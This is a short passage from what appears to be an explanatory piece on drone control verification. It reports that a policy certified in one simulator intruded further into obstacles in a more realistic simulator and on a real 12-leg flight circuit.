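It would still certify the drone's behaviour only in the simulator. When Tan and colleagues moved their policy to a more realistic simulator without retraining, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose, on average, from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres. On a real 12-leg circuit, the drone reached every goal but intruded up to 8 centimetres into an obstacle on one leg.
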